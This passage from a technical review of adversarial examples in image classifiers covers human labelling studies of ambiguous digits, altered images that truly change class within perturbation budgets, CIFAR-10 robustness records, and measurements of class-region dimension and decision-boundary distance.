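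In both cases a diffusion model trained on MNIST kept the pictures looking like handwriting. Without it, many were unrecognisable and people answered almost at random. Wei and colleagues also filtered the pictures with a network that predicted whether people would accept them as digits. The readable strokes are therefore due in large part to the diffusion model and the filter, whereas in Krotov and Hopfield's experiment they could come only from the classifier. Wei and colleagues' results are evidence of how people respond to in-between digits, but much weaker evidence of which classifiers produce them.

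After excluding people who did badly on ordinary digits, the researchers had 116,715 answers from 246 participants to 19,943 pictures. Participants had no time limit and chose from all ten digits. The researchers counted a picture as a success if at least 80% of answers were one of the two intended digits and each got at least 10%. They counted a picture as biased if nearly everyone chose the same intended digit. Successes and biased pictures together made up close to 80% of the total, but about half of all pictures produced almost no disagreement.

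The success rate depended heavily on the pair of digits. It was above 35% for 1 and 7, 1 and 2, and 4 and 9, and below 3% for 1 and 8, 2 and 9, and 7 and 8. There are plausible shapes between a 4 and a 9, but a shape halfway between a 7 and an 8 may look like neither, or like a third digit.

The threshold for success is low enough that an "ambiguous" picture in this dataset may be one that five out of six people read the same way. Each picture got about six answers, so one person choosing the second digit gives it 17%. Some of those choices will be slips, though a random slip lands on the intended second digit only about one time in ten.

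A classifier's uncertainty did not predict people's uncertainty well. For one convolutional network, the correlation between its uncertainty about a picture and the spread of human answers was only 0.08. This may be partly because the researchers had selected pictures for their position relative to the classifiers' boundaries, which leaves less variation to correlate. After further training on people's answers, the correlation rose to 0.74. So the pictures contained information about where people hesitate that the network had not learned to use from training on MNIST labels.

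People may disagree about an image because each person wavers or because different people consistently see different digits. Wei and colleagues found evidence for some consistent differences. Networks adjusted to individual participants predicted those participants' answers about 5 percentage points better than a network adjusted to the whole group, and the adjustment helped for 241 of the 246 people. The researchers then invited 18 people to the laboratory, fitted a network to each, and made images intended to look like one digit to one person and another digit to their partner. The share of images that split a pair between the two intended digits was only about 3 percentage points higher than with the earlier images, but when a pair did split, each person saw the digit intended for them about 12 points more often. The boundary between digits such as 4 and 9 seems to vary slightly from person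 to person.

They also extended the method to photographs of nine kinds of object, and it was easier to make people disagree about these than about digits.

### What a forced choice can show

Nearly all of these experiments used a forced choice, in which the participant must pick from a fixed list. The method can detect influences too weak for people to mention, but the percentage correct doesn't show what they experienced, because different experiences can produce the same percentage. Suppose people choose the more cat-like picture correctly 52% of the time. They might see something cat-like on 4% of trials and guess on the rest, since 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.5 = 0.52. Or every picture might slightly bias every answer. Veerabadran and colleagues found no sign that a few unusual pictures were responsible, which rules out one version of the first explanation.

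The choice of options also affects the answers. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019), people often picked the label that a machine had given to an adversarial image, even when the image looked like television static. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers found that this agreement was weak and varied a lot between people and images. Because the list of possible answers was short, participants could make educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. For example, the red stitching in Nguyen and colleagues' fooling image is enough to choose between "baseball" and "broccoli". When Dujmović and colleagues controlled for the choice of images and options, agreement fell to near chance.

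This criticism applies to the later studies to different degrees. Veerabadran and colleagues told participants that their answers would be compared with a machine's, which might have encouraged some to guess what a machine would say, even though the instructions asked for their own judgment. In Gaziv and colleagues' study, participants chose the target from nine labels 60% of the time, which is hard to explain by a vague hint of colour. When some perturbations were started from random noise instead, participants chose the target 70% of the time, although the pictures for some classes often looked unconvincing. A participant who chose "frog" may have seen a frog, or may only have thought the picture looked more like a frog than like the other eight options.

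A "cannot tell" button would separate some of these cases. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a study that would include one, record how long people take, and compare each perturbation with random noise of the same L2 size. So far the paper reports results from substitute recognition programs but no human data.

When viewers can choose only one class, their answers don't reveal whether they see a blend of two. When Gaziv and colleagues aimed pictures at two classes at once, such as frog and bird, perfect success would have meant that half the answers were "frog" and half were "bird". That result could come from viewers who all see both animals and pick one, or from two groups that each see only one animal. Similarly, when most people call an altered picture of a dog a bird, they may still see the dog, but nobody asked them. Experimenters could find out by letting people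 tick every class they see or rate each class separately, but none of these experiments did so.

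## When the altered image really has changed class

A robustness test gives every altered image the label of its original. If an attacker turns a photograph of a dog into something that people call a bird, the test still counts "dog" as correct and "bird" as an error. This rule works only if no change within the perturbation budget can alter the class. Experiments with people have shown that some perturbations do alter it, though mostly at larger budgets than the standard tests allow.

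### One grey picture for every class

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the L-infinity budget is 0.5. Every value in that range is within 0.5 of the middle, so an attacker can set every pixel of any image to 0.5 without exceeding the budget, which turns every 4 and every 9 into the same grey square.

A classifier has to give that grey square one label, say "4", so it is wrong about every attacked image from the other nine classes. If the ten classes are equally common, no classifier can exceed 10% accuracy under attack. Choosing the label at random doesn't help, because the probabilities of the ten labels add up to 1, so the average accuracy across the classes is still 10%.

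The L2 version uses the midpoint (the pixel-by-pixel average) of two digits. If a 4 and a 9 are an L2 distance D apart, their midpoint is D/2 from each. An attacker with a budget of D/2 or more can turn either digit into the midpoint, and the test then requires two different labels for the same picture. The two digit templates in the earlier example are 10 apart, so no classifier can be right about both at a budget of 5. A 4 and a 9 that differ only by a six-pixel stroke of darkness 0.7 are about 1.71 apart, so a budget of 0.86 is enough, which is less than the 1.5 at which Schott and colleagues compared classifiers.

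Below these limits, a perfect score may be possible but may not mean much. For example, at an L-infinity budget of 0.4, a classifier that rounds every pixel at 0.5 would recover a purely black-and-white digit exactly, so no attack could change its answer. But that answer is wrong if people see a different digit in the altered image.

### Changes that people see and robust classifiers ignore

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) deliberately made such images in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. In an invariance-based adversarial example, a change within the perturbation budget alters the class that people see but not the classifier's label. They call the more familiar kind sensitivity-based.

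Their program did not use the classifiers it was meant to fool. For each test digit, it rotated, shifted, sheared and resized training digits of other classes, then chose the version closest to the test digit. To change as few pixels as possible, it grouped the pixels that differed strongly into clusters and tried adding each combination of clusters to the original. An image-generating network helped to pick the combination that looked most like the new class. To turn an 8 into a 3, for instance, the program needs to change only some of the pixels that differ. For the L-infinity version, it moved every pixel towards the chosen digit as far as the limit allowed.

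Forty people labelled the results, mixed with ordinary digits. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a label other than the original one. Tramèr and colleagues then checked how often several classifiers gave the new label to the digits that had changed for people:

| Change to the digit | Changed class for people | Ordinary network agrees | ABS agrees | ABS with rounded pixels agrees | Adversarially trained network agrees |
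|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few pixels (about 26 on average) | 55% | 80% | 58% | 47% | 56% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Every pixel by up to 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 18% | 8% | 16% |

The adversarially trained network was trained at an L-infinity budget of 0.3, so only the middle row falls within the budget it was meant to withstand. In that row, it never gave the label that people gave. The program altered only 100 digits for each row, so the 0% figures come from about 21 pictures. Still, the ordinary network agreed with people most often in every row.

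Rounding explains the most extreme case. It erases most changes of 0.3, so the rounded version of ABS receives almost the same image as it did before the alteration, regardless of what people see in the altered image. In the standard test at a budget of 0.4, rounding gave this version 60% accuracy.

One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand, in a program that enforced the budget. People assigned 26% of these digits to a new class at a budget of 0.3 and 88% at 0.4, compared with 37% for the automated method at 0.4. The automated search had therefore missed many possible class changes.

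The edited digits also showed that a correct proof can guarantee that a classifier's label stays the same even where it should change. One classifier was proven to keep the correct label on at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. It gave the original label on 96% of the automated examples but agreed with people on only 63% of them, and on 12% of the edited ones. A program that always repeated the original label would also score 63% and 12%, because those are the shares of digits that had not changed class for people.

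### Too sensitive or too insensitive

Tramèr and colleagues argue that no single budget can prevent both kinds of error. For an image x, they define ε*(x) as the size of the smallest perturbation that makes people see another class. Under the usual norms, many harmless changes are larger than ε*(x).

For example, suppose a 4 has a vertical stroke one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall. Moving the stroke one pixel sideways empties 20 pixels and fills 20 others, an L2 change of √40 ≈ 6.3, but the digit is still a 4. Closing the gap at the top might take only the six-pixel stroke, with an L2 size of 1.71. A classifier that is robust only up to 1.71 is too sensitive, since it may fail when the stroke moves. But a classifier that keeps its label under every change of up to 6.3 is too insensitive, since it will still call the digit a 4 after the gap is closed.

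The same conflict affects photographs of small objects. The researchers replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change of L2 size 19, and random noise of that size was imperceptible. But 19 is several times the usual budget for training robust ImageNet classifiers, so the example does not show that many images in ordinary ImageNet tests have changed class.

On MNIST, networks' labels for the invariance-based examples matched people's labels less and less often as the L-infinity training budget rose from 0 to 0.4, and even budgets below 0.1 did some harm. A network trained at 0.2 was not robust at 0.3, where it had only 6% accuracy in the standard test, yet it was worse than an ordinary network at detecting real class changes of that size.

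Such training can succeed because MNIST contains few in-between digits to serve as counterexamples. The digits are centred and mostly black and white, so a classifier can use shortcuts that work only on MNIST. For instance, the number of pixels darker than one half is a fairly good clue to an 8 in MNIST. Changes of up to 0.4 barely affect that number, but it is a poor guide to whether a new drawing is an 8. When Tramèr and colleagues also rotated and shifted the digits during training, the networks' labels matched people's more often, though networks trained at large budgets still did worse than an ordinary network.

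### A human check on CIFAR-10

The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8 is far too small to turn an ordinary photograph grey. The only way to find out whether class changes matter at this budget is to look at the attacked pictures. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) did so in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, after setting a new record with a network trained on 500 million pictures, most of them synthetic. The network labelled 93.68% of the test photographs correctly without an attack and 73.71% under AutoAttack.

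They had also estimated how far more computing power could raise the second figure. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million pictures each and fitted the loss under attack with the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of adjustable weights, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are fitted constants. With α = 0.24, ten times as many weights reduce the first term by only 42%. As N and D grow without limit, both fractions vanish and the loss approaches E, which they estimated at 0.48 for perfect synthetic pictures. A straight line fitted to their networks, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × L, converts this to about 90%. They estimated that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

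The 90% ceiling is extrapolated a long way from networks that score well below it. A second formula, fitted to more of the data, gives a lowest possible loss of 0.52, which corresponds to about 87% on the same line.

Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that the record network got wrong, and could mark each answer as low or high confidence. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of those, or about 280, the network and most of the human raters chose the same wrong class. The other invalid pictures showed no clear object.

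The attack clearly changed the class of roughly 3% of the 10,000 test pictures and made about another 4% unreadable. These pictures unfairly lower the record network's score, but they don't explain most of its failures, since 72% of the pictures that fooled it (1,902) still counted as valid.

The three people averaged about 64% on the 2,629 attacked pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would label the remaining 7,371 perfectly, and so estimated human accuracy over the whole attacked test set at 90.46%. If people mislabelled 2% of those 7,371, the estimate would fall to about 89%.

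Three raters from one team are a small sample, and they knew the dataset and that the pictures had been attacked. The record network also mislabels about 630 unaltered test photographs, some of which are probably hard for people too. However, each rater did at least 21% better on the unaltered versions of the pictures, so the attack must have caused much of the difficulty.

Bartoldson and colleagues point out that the human figure, 90.46%, is close to the limit from their formula. The match is suggestive, but the two figures measure different things. The human figure comes from pictures made to fool one particular network. An attacker facing a better network would have to make different pictures, and more of those might have changed class.

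Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, describes a more informal check on CIFAR-100 at the same budget. Fort showed a lecture audience two attacked pictures and a short list of classes. Most of the audience called an altered house a road and an altered sea a mountain, as the classifier had. We can't estimate how often this happens from two selected pictures, and the short list made it easier for the audience to agree with the classifier.

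A coding error can also produce false class changes. Zhang and colleagues first attacked a version of the defence in Fort's classifier with a program that ran in rounds. Each round measured the change from the previous round's output instead of from the original picture. Fort measured changes of about 30 after four rounds, although the limit was 8. Zhang and colleagues corrected the error and now recommend saving the finished pictures and checking them with a separate program.

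### The current record

Robustness on CIFAR-10 has improved only slightly since the human check. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed 98 CIFAR-10 classifiers from RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack. The most robust classifier had 75.28% accuracy at a budget of 8 and 93.6% on unaltered photographs. This second figure is still almost six points below the 99.5% that the best ordinary classifier reaches.

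The leading entry is *MeanSparse*, by Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), which raised the record from 73.71% without retraining the network. The method measures the average value of each internal feature on the training pictures. When a new picture produces a value close to that average, the method replaces it with the average, which removes small variations that an attacker could exploit. This also makes the gradient zero there, so some of the gain could come from gradient masking. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, came close with an adversarially trained vision transformer that reached 74.97% under attack and 95.76% without one.

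Both scores use the original labels, and neither paper's robustness figure separates valid from invalid pictures. We cannot subtract the 727 invalid pictures from the new records, because an attack on a different network produces different pictures. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* provides newer human labels, but they are for 1,008 generated pictures on which robust ImageNet classifiers disagree, not for attacked test photographs.

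### Possible remedies

Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing a test photograph if the attack can make it invalid. Removing those 727 photographs raises their network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% (7,371 of 9,273) and estimated human accuracy to 96.46%.

Removing these pictures can make the classifier look more robust than it is. All 727 had fooled it, so removing them can only raise its score. A different perturbation of some of the same photographs might fool it without changing what people see, which would be a real failure. A fairer test would discard the invalid picture but keep the original photograph and continue searching for a valid attack on it. That would require more human labelling for every classifier and every new attack.

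In *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (2020), a person compares each altered picture with its intended label and can answer that it matches the label, shows something else, is unclear or shows nothing meaningful. The paper notes that the only ways to avoid label errors completely are to have people check the pictures or to allow only changes that could never alter the class, which is very restrictive.

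Invalid pictures can also enter adversarial training. Bartoldson and colleagues show a training attack that turned a horse into something between a horse and a dog, but the network was still trained to call it a horse. They suggest removing such pictures, but training uses far too many for people to inspect. Another option is correcting the labels. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023), ten people relabelled 500 altered digits, and the researchers retrained networks on the most common answer for each. This works better for a 3 that has clearly become a 5 than for a digit on which people are evenly split.

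A test could keep the budget for each image below that image's ε*(x), giving a 4 with a narrow gap a smaller budget than a 4 with a wide one. But nobody knows ε*(x) in advance. Finding one class-changing perturbation gives only an upper bound on ε*(x), since a smaller one may exist. The hand-edited digits show how much an automatic search can miss.

Even the correct budget would set the same size limit for changes in every direction. If a stroke of size 1.71 turns a 4 into a 9, the budget has to stay below 1.71 for speckle too, although the 4 would still be readable under much stronger speckle. So the test would miss failures caused by large changes that don't alter the digit's class.

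**Perceptual distances.** Replacing the norm with a measure of how different two pictures look to people would deal with that problem directly. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* gives a reason to want one. It compares crafted perturbations that keep a classifier's label with random noise of exactly the same L2 size. On CIFAR-10, at the largest size, a separate network recognised 49% of pictures with the crafted change but only about 15% of those with random noise. (The paper does include a small pilot with people. Its five participants also found the crafted pictures harder to recognise than the classifier did, but there were too few of them to compare the two kinds of change.)

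Tramèr and colleagues proved that a perfect distance would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Under a perfect distance, every picture is closer to all pictures of its own class than to any picture of another class. With such a distance, one could store a single example of each class and correctly label any new picture by finding the nearest example. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives a perfect distance, which is 0 between two pictures with the same label and 1 between two with different labels.

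That requirement is much stricter than a robustness test needs. It is enough to have a distance measure under which small changes keep the class and a useful range of harmless changes count as small. An imperfect perceptual distance could still do this better than L2 or L-infinity. But if the distance is computed by a trained network, an attacker may be able to fool that network too, by finding a change that measures as small but that people see as a new class.

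## How large the class regions are and how close the boundary lies

When an attack alters an image of a 4 until it reaches the decision boundary, the result is a single point on that boundary. The region that the classifier labels "9" extends far beyond this point, and the boundary may be just as close to the original image in many other directions. Researchers have measured how widely the images in a class region spread out and how far the boundary lies from ordinary photographs in dozens of directions.

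### Sampling everything a network calls a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all images that a network assigns to one class with over 90% confidence. For "cat", this set can include photographs of cats and fooling images. To draw each sample, they started from uniform random noise and used gradient ascent to raise the network's probability for "cat" until it passed 90%, keeping the pixels within the valid range. For CIFAR-10, they used up to a million samples.

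They estimated a region's dimension from the spread of its samples. They found the perpendicular directions along which the samples vary without correlation, and measured the variance λ along each. The participation ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If the samples have a variance of 9 in each of two directions and none in the others, the ratio is 18²/162 = 2. Adding a third direction with a variance of 1 raises it only to 19²/163 ≈ 2.2, so directions with low variance add little. Equal variance in all 3,072 directions of a CIFAR-10 picture gives a ratio of 3,072.

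| Images | Participation ratio | Dimensions of pixel space |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one CIFAR-10 class | about 10 | 3,072 |
| Class regions of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks | about 250 | 3,072 |
| Class regions of a standard CIFAR-10 network | about 3,060 | 3,072 |
| Photographs of one ImageNet class | about 20 | 150,528 |
| Class regions of a standard ImageNet network | over 130,000 | 150,528 |

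CLIP, which matches pictures to text, also had very large regions, with a ratio above 135,000. The region for a string of random letters was as large as the region for "a photo of a bedroom", and samples from both looked like noise.

Samples from the CIFAR-10 regions were recognisable only when the region was small and the network robust. One network with 71% accuracy under attack produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer from regions with ratios of 140, 133 and 80. Another, with 60% accuracy, produced recognisable dogs and horses from regions with ratios of about 300. A third was still fairly robust, with 43% accuracy under attack, but its ratios ran from 1,397 to 3,016 and all its samples looked like noise.

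Santurkar et al. and Aggarwal et al. got recognisable pictures from robust networks by starting their searches from blurry patches of colour or from photographs. A search that starts from noise can end in parts of the class region that those searches never reach.

Samples that were less spread out still varied in largely different directions from photographs of the class. Salvatore and colleagues compared the main directions of variation in each, and even for the most robust networks, the two sets matched only slightly better than random directions would.

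### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region with more dimensions fills more of pixel space, so any given image is closer to it. They worked this out for an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that has width in d directions and none in the other D − d. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is roughly

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The random image and the ellipsoid's centre are independent points in the space of valid pictures, and along any one direction the squared gap between them averages 1/6. In the D − d directions without width, nothing closes this gap, which gives the first term. In the other d directions, the image is about √(d/6) from the centre, and the ellipsoid covers the first R of that.

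Their simulation drew the radii evenly from 6 to 30, which makes R about 19.3. For D = 3,072, the formula gives a squared distance of about 510 at d = 10, 470 at d = 250 and 13 at d = 3,060. The last value is too low because the formula replaces the unequal radii with one average, which doesn't account for the short radii, along which a random image lies furthest outside the ellipsoid. Salvatore and colleagues put the squared distance for a full-dimensional ellipsoid at about 50.

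Even a squared distance of 50 is too large to account for adversarial examples. It equals an L2 distance of about 7, while the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8 allows an L2 change of at most 1.74. The ellipsoid shows how dimension can affect distance, but real class regions must come much closer to photographs than the ellipsoid does.

Measurements on real networks followed the predicted trend. Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack tended to have lower participation ratios. The squared distance from random noise to the sample the search reached was about 600 for the smallest regions and fell towards zero for the largest. Distances from photographs were slightly shorter and correlated with the distances from noise.

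### What the participation ratio measures

Strictly speaking, all of these regions have the full 3,072 dimensions. A network's probabilities change continuously with the pixels, so if an image gets 95% for "cat", every image close enough to it gets more than 90%, and the region has some width in every direction around that image. A low participation ratio means that the samples vary much more in some directions than in others, just as a sheet of paper has three dimensions but is very thin in one of them.

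The ratio also depends on where the search starts. By the same calculation, a million images of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, slightly below 3,072 because the sample is finite. The standard network's ratio is 3,060, and its samples end very close to their starting points, so most of their spread probably comes from the initial noise. The participation ratio and the distance are therefore hardly independent measurements, because a search that moves farther from the noise has more opportunity to change its spread. The network still gives high confidence to images very close to almost any noise, which is a serious flaw.

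The 90% confidence threshold also complicates the size comparison. Standard networks often give at least 95% confidence to photographs they classify correctly, whereas robust ones typically give 60% to 70%. The threshold therefore includes most ordinary photographs for a standard network but excludes most of them for a robust one. Some of the difference in size could come from comparing a broad part of a standard network's class region with only the most confident part of a robust network's.

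Dimension and robustness are correlated, but greater robustness could be the cause of lower dimension rather than its result. Adversarial training directly pushes the boundary away from the training pictures, which may be why the samples are less spread out. A better test would be to train networks to have small regions without using any adversarial examples, then attack those networks.

In an earlier study, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (2022), Fort, Cubuk and colleagues found a relationship with the opposite sign. They started from a photograph of another class and searched for the target class only within a random flat slice of pixel space through that photograph. They measured how many dimensions the slice needed before the search typically reached 50% probability for the target class. Two flat sheets in a D-dimensional space generally meet once their dimensions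 add up to D, so if a 60-dimensional slice is just large enough, the class region has about D − 60 dimensions. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was above 3,000 for every class.

In this study, better networks had higher-dimensional class regions. More training data raised the dimension, random labels lowered it, and networks with higher-dimensional regions coped better with random noise and 15 kinds of image corruption. This does not directly contradict the later result, because resistance to random damage is different from resistance to an attacker. If the cat region is easy to reach from anywhere, a network might be more likely to keep the right label on a noisy cat image, but an attacker could also more easily move a dog image into that region. Still, a small region is not in general a sign of a good classifier.

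Averaging the outputs of several networks was the exception, since it improved accuracy and lowered the dimension of the class regions. Fort and colleagues found that, for small groups, each added network ruled out about as many further directions as the first. This is consistent with the recognisable shapes that Elsayed and colleagues and Menn and colleagues produced by attacking many networks. Fewer changes to an image will alter every network's classification, and visibly changing the image's class is one of them.

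### Fifty perpendicular directions

Paiton and colleagues measured the distance to the boundary from 100 CIFAR-10 test photographs. For each photograph, they searched for the smallest perturbation that produced any wrong label. They then searched for the smallest one at right angles to the first, and continued until they had 50 perturbations, all at right angles to each other. The search is approximate, so the boundary may be closer than they measured.

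The search found 50 perpendicular directions for every photograph, with both standard and adversarially trained networks, so the boundaries around these photographs must bend. Moving at right angles to the shortest path towards a flat boundary never brings an image closer to it. A picture of a dog has nine other classes to cross into, so flat boundaries could supply at most nine perpendicular directions.

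Their accuracy figures for a ResNet-50 show how close the boundary is. The table gives the share of photographs for which the first and the tenth direction reach it within a given L2 distance:

| L2 distance | Standard, first direction | Standard, tenth direction | Adversarially trained, first direction | Adversarially trained, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46% | 12% | 5% | 0% |
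| 0.25 | 98% | 89% | 12% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 28% | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 19% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 81% |

With the standard network, a defence that blocked the nine directions in which the boundary is closest to a photograph would hardly help, because the boundary is nearly as close in the tenth. Adversarial training with an L2 budget of 0.5 moved the boundary further away in all of these directions.

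Paiton and colleagues also tried random directions within the space spanned by the 50 perturbations, and the boundary was usually only a little further away than along the perturbations themselves. This counts against an early suggestion that adversarial examples sit in rare, isolated pockets. The training method affected the distances much more than the network's design or its accuracy on ordinary pictures did.

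Curvature measures how sharply the boundary bends. It is one divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the boundary in a given direction, so a flat boundary has zero curvature. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, both near the altered images and between pairs of ordinary test photographs. The boundary bent most in the directions that the attack had found, and much less in random ones.

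The flatness of the boundary affects how much we can learn from a single altered image. The shortest-step formula assumes a flat boundary, so it should describe perturbations better for a robust network, whose boundary is flatter. But that boundary is also farther away, and even a gentle bend can have a larger effect over a longer distance.

The search was less successful on MNIST, where it found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of the digits. Most MNIST pixels are at or near the limits of the valid range, and the boundary lay outside that range in many directions.

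### Which classes are the neighbours?

Paiton and colleagues tested whether robust boundaries run mainly between classes that look alike. If they do, perturbing an image of a deer should mostly change its label to horse or another similar animal. They recorded the new label for each of the 50 directions and measured how varied the labels were by their entropy, which is zero when every direction leads to the same class and highest when all nine other classes are equally common.

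Adversarial training raised the entropy for eight of the ten classes and lowered it for birds and ships. For deer, it rose from 1.41 to 1.98. If these are natural logarithms, the usual choice, the mix of neighbouring classes was as varied as about four equally common classes before and seven after. In a larger network, a WideResNet-70-16, the entropy rose for six classes, and several of the differences were tiny. Paiton and colleagues conclude that adversarial training weakens the link between which classes are neighbours and which are similar in meaning.

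Flattening could also produce this result. A sharply bent boundary can supply many directions towards the same class, but a flat one supplies only its single perpendicular, so once the search has used the short path from "deer" to "horse", the remaining directions must lead to other classes. A robust network could therefore have "horse" as the nearest neighbour of nearly every deer and still show an even mix of classes over 50 directions. Counting only the first direction for each picture would be a fairer test, but with ten pictures per class the sample would be very small.

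Blending can also be visible when a class has a varied mix of neighbours. Ships and cars are not especially similar, but when the adversarially trained network mislabelled ships as cars, the perturbations had added shapes that looked like wheels. Paiton and colleagues thought that one such ship, with a perturbation of L2 size 1.12, could pass for a car at first glance, while a horse with a larger perturbation of 1.2 was still clearly a horse. These are their own impressions of a few examples.

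The evidence suggests that, after robust training, changing an image enough to move it into another class is more likely to add visible features of that class, whether or not the two classes look alike. It does not support the stronger claim that robust training leaves boundaries only between similar classes.

### Attacks confined to natural-looking images

The distances so far are for attacks that can change the pixels in any way. An attack can instead be limited to the thin surface on which natural images lie. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) compared the two kinds of attack in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*. They used images of the letters A to J, which they generated by shifting, rotating, shearing and resizing letters from 1,000 fonts, so they knew this surface exactly.

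After an ordinary attack on images of letters, the original letter was almost always the closest point to the altered image on the surface where the unaltered letters lie. The attack had therefore moved each image nearly at right angles to that surface, and the altered image's distance from the surface was about the full length of the perturbation.

The restricted attack changed the generator's settings instead of the pixels. On real data, it used a separate encoder and decoder trained for each class, much like those in ABS, and changed a picture's code within a limit to raise the classifier's loss. These adversarial examples were harder to find and usually needed larger pixel changes, but a person could make sense of the changes, such as the removal of the tail from a handwritten 8 or the collar from a pullover.

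As more training data improved accuracy on new pictures, attacks along the surface succeeded less often, while ordinary attacks succeeded about as often as before. Stutz and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples on the surface are essentially the mistakes a classifier makes on unfamiliar but natural pictures. Training on such examples also improved accuracy, most of all when the researchers knew the surface exactly.

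A class-specific decoder is meant to keep the true label fixed, but it does so only if it never produces images of another class. A decoder trained on 4s with nearly closed tops might produce something people call a 9. Stutz and colleagues define an on-surface adversarial example as one whose original class is still the most probable. Nobody knows those probabilities on real data, so they relied on the decoders to meet this condition.

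In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) proposed that the boundary moves close to the whole surface of natural images early in training. Training then bends the boundary slightly to one side or the other, forming shallow dimples that put each image on the correct side. The shortest way across the boundary is therefore to leave the surface. In their view, adversarial training mainly deepens the dimples.

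A flat boundary shows how deeper dimples could turn noise into a blend. Let the boundary be a distance a away if we move straight off the surface and b away if we move along it. The shortest step has a part off the surface and a part along it, in the ratio b to a:

| Distance off the surface, a | Distance along the surface, b | Length of shortest step | Part off the surface | Part along the surface |
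|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.79 | 1.60 | 0.80 |

In this example, the distance along the surface stays the same, but the visible part of the shortest step becomes 80 times as large. This can happen without the network learning anything new about how the classes look.

Shamir and colleagues separated real perturbations in this way, using an autoencoder to estimate the surface. For an 8 pushed towards "2", the part along the surface was faint and opened the two loops of the 8, while the part off the surface was larger and hard to interpret. The part off the surface alone almost changed the label, while the part along it barely affected the scores. When they confined the whole attack to the surface, a 7 pushed towards "9" gained a loop at the top, and an airplane pushed towards "bird" changed colour and got shorter wings. These perturbations were much larger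 than the ones that left the surface.

This agrees with Menn and colleagues' finding that ordinary speckled perturbations contain recognisable shapes. The direct evidence for the two training phases comes mostly from data with two or three dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 network, Shamir and colleagues could show only that the average distance to the boundary dropped in the first few passes through the data and then stopped falling. They also leave open why one network's adversarial examples often fool another.

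Adversarial training gives little protection against attacks through a generator. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, trained CIFAR-10 networks on ordinary attacks, on attacks that change a generator's code, or on both:

| Training | Accuracy under ordinary attack | Accuracy under generator attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.39% | 3.41% |
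| On ordinary attacks | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| On generator attacks | 3.21% | 26.66% |
| On both | 49.77% | 28.54% |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because a small change to the code can change the pixels a lot, and some of the generated pictures may no longer show their original class. Xiao and colleagues therefore also ran attacks with a fixed L2 budget, restricted to certain directions. The attack cut a standard network's accuracy to 12% when it could use only the 500 directions in which the training pictures of a class vary most, and to 22% when it could use only the 500 in which they vary least.

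This is hard to reconcile with the idea that attackers gain mainly by leaving the surface. However, 500 straight directions only roughly approximate a thin, curved surface, and many combinations of them do not look like photographs.

Diffusion models can now produce more convincing pictures for such attacks. In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) observed that unaltered photographs that classifiers get wrong often contain elements of the wrongly predicted class. Simply adding a classifier's gradient to the image-generation process produced nearly the same picture with an ordinary faint perturbation. To avoid this, they steered the diffusion model towards images that belong to both the true and the wrong class, and averaged the classifier's gradient over transformed copies of the picture.

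Collins and colleagues used a diffusion model to generate images that mix features of two classes. These images fooled classifiers that had not been used to make them, and did so much more often than earlier attacks. Their statistics were also closer to those of real misclassified photographs. The mixture of classes is partly a result of the method, which directed the model to produce it. But the transfer between classifiers suggests that different networks make similar mistakes when a natural-looking picture contains features of two classes.

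## Whether robust classifiers and people divide images in the same place

The size of a class region and the distance to its boundary describe only the classifier. People also sort pictures into classes, so they have boundaries too. A person's boundary between 4 and 9 consists of the pictures they are equally inclined to call a 4 or a 9.

Suppose a person and a classifier both tell a 4 from a 9 by how dark the stroke across the gap at the top is, on a scale from 0 (blank paper) to 1 (full ink). The classifier switches to "9" at 0.3 and the person at 0.6. An attack on a 4 that stops at the classifier's boundary leaves a grey stroke of 0.3. The picture has visible features of both digits, but the person still reads a 4. If the attack is allowed to change the image more, it darkens the stroke to 0.9, and both answer "9". The person and the classifier use the same feature, but they disagree on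 every picture with a stroke between 0.3 and 0.6.

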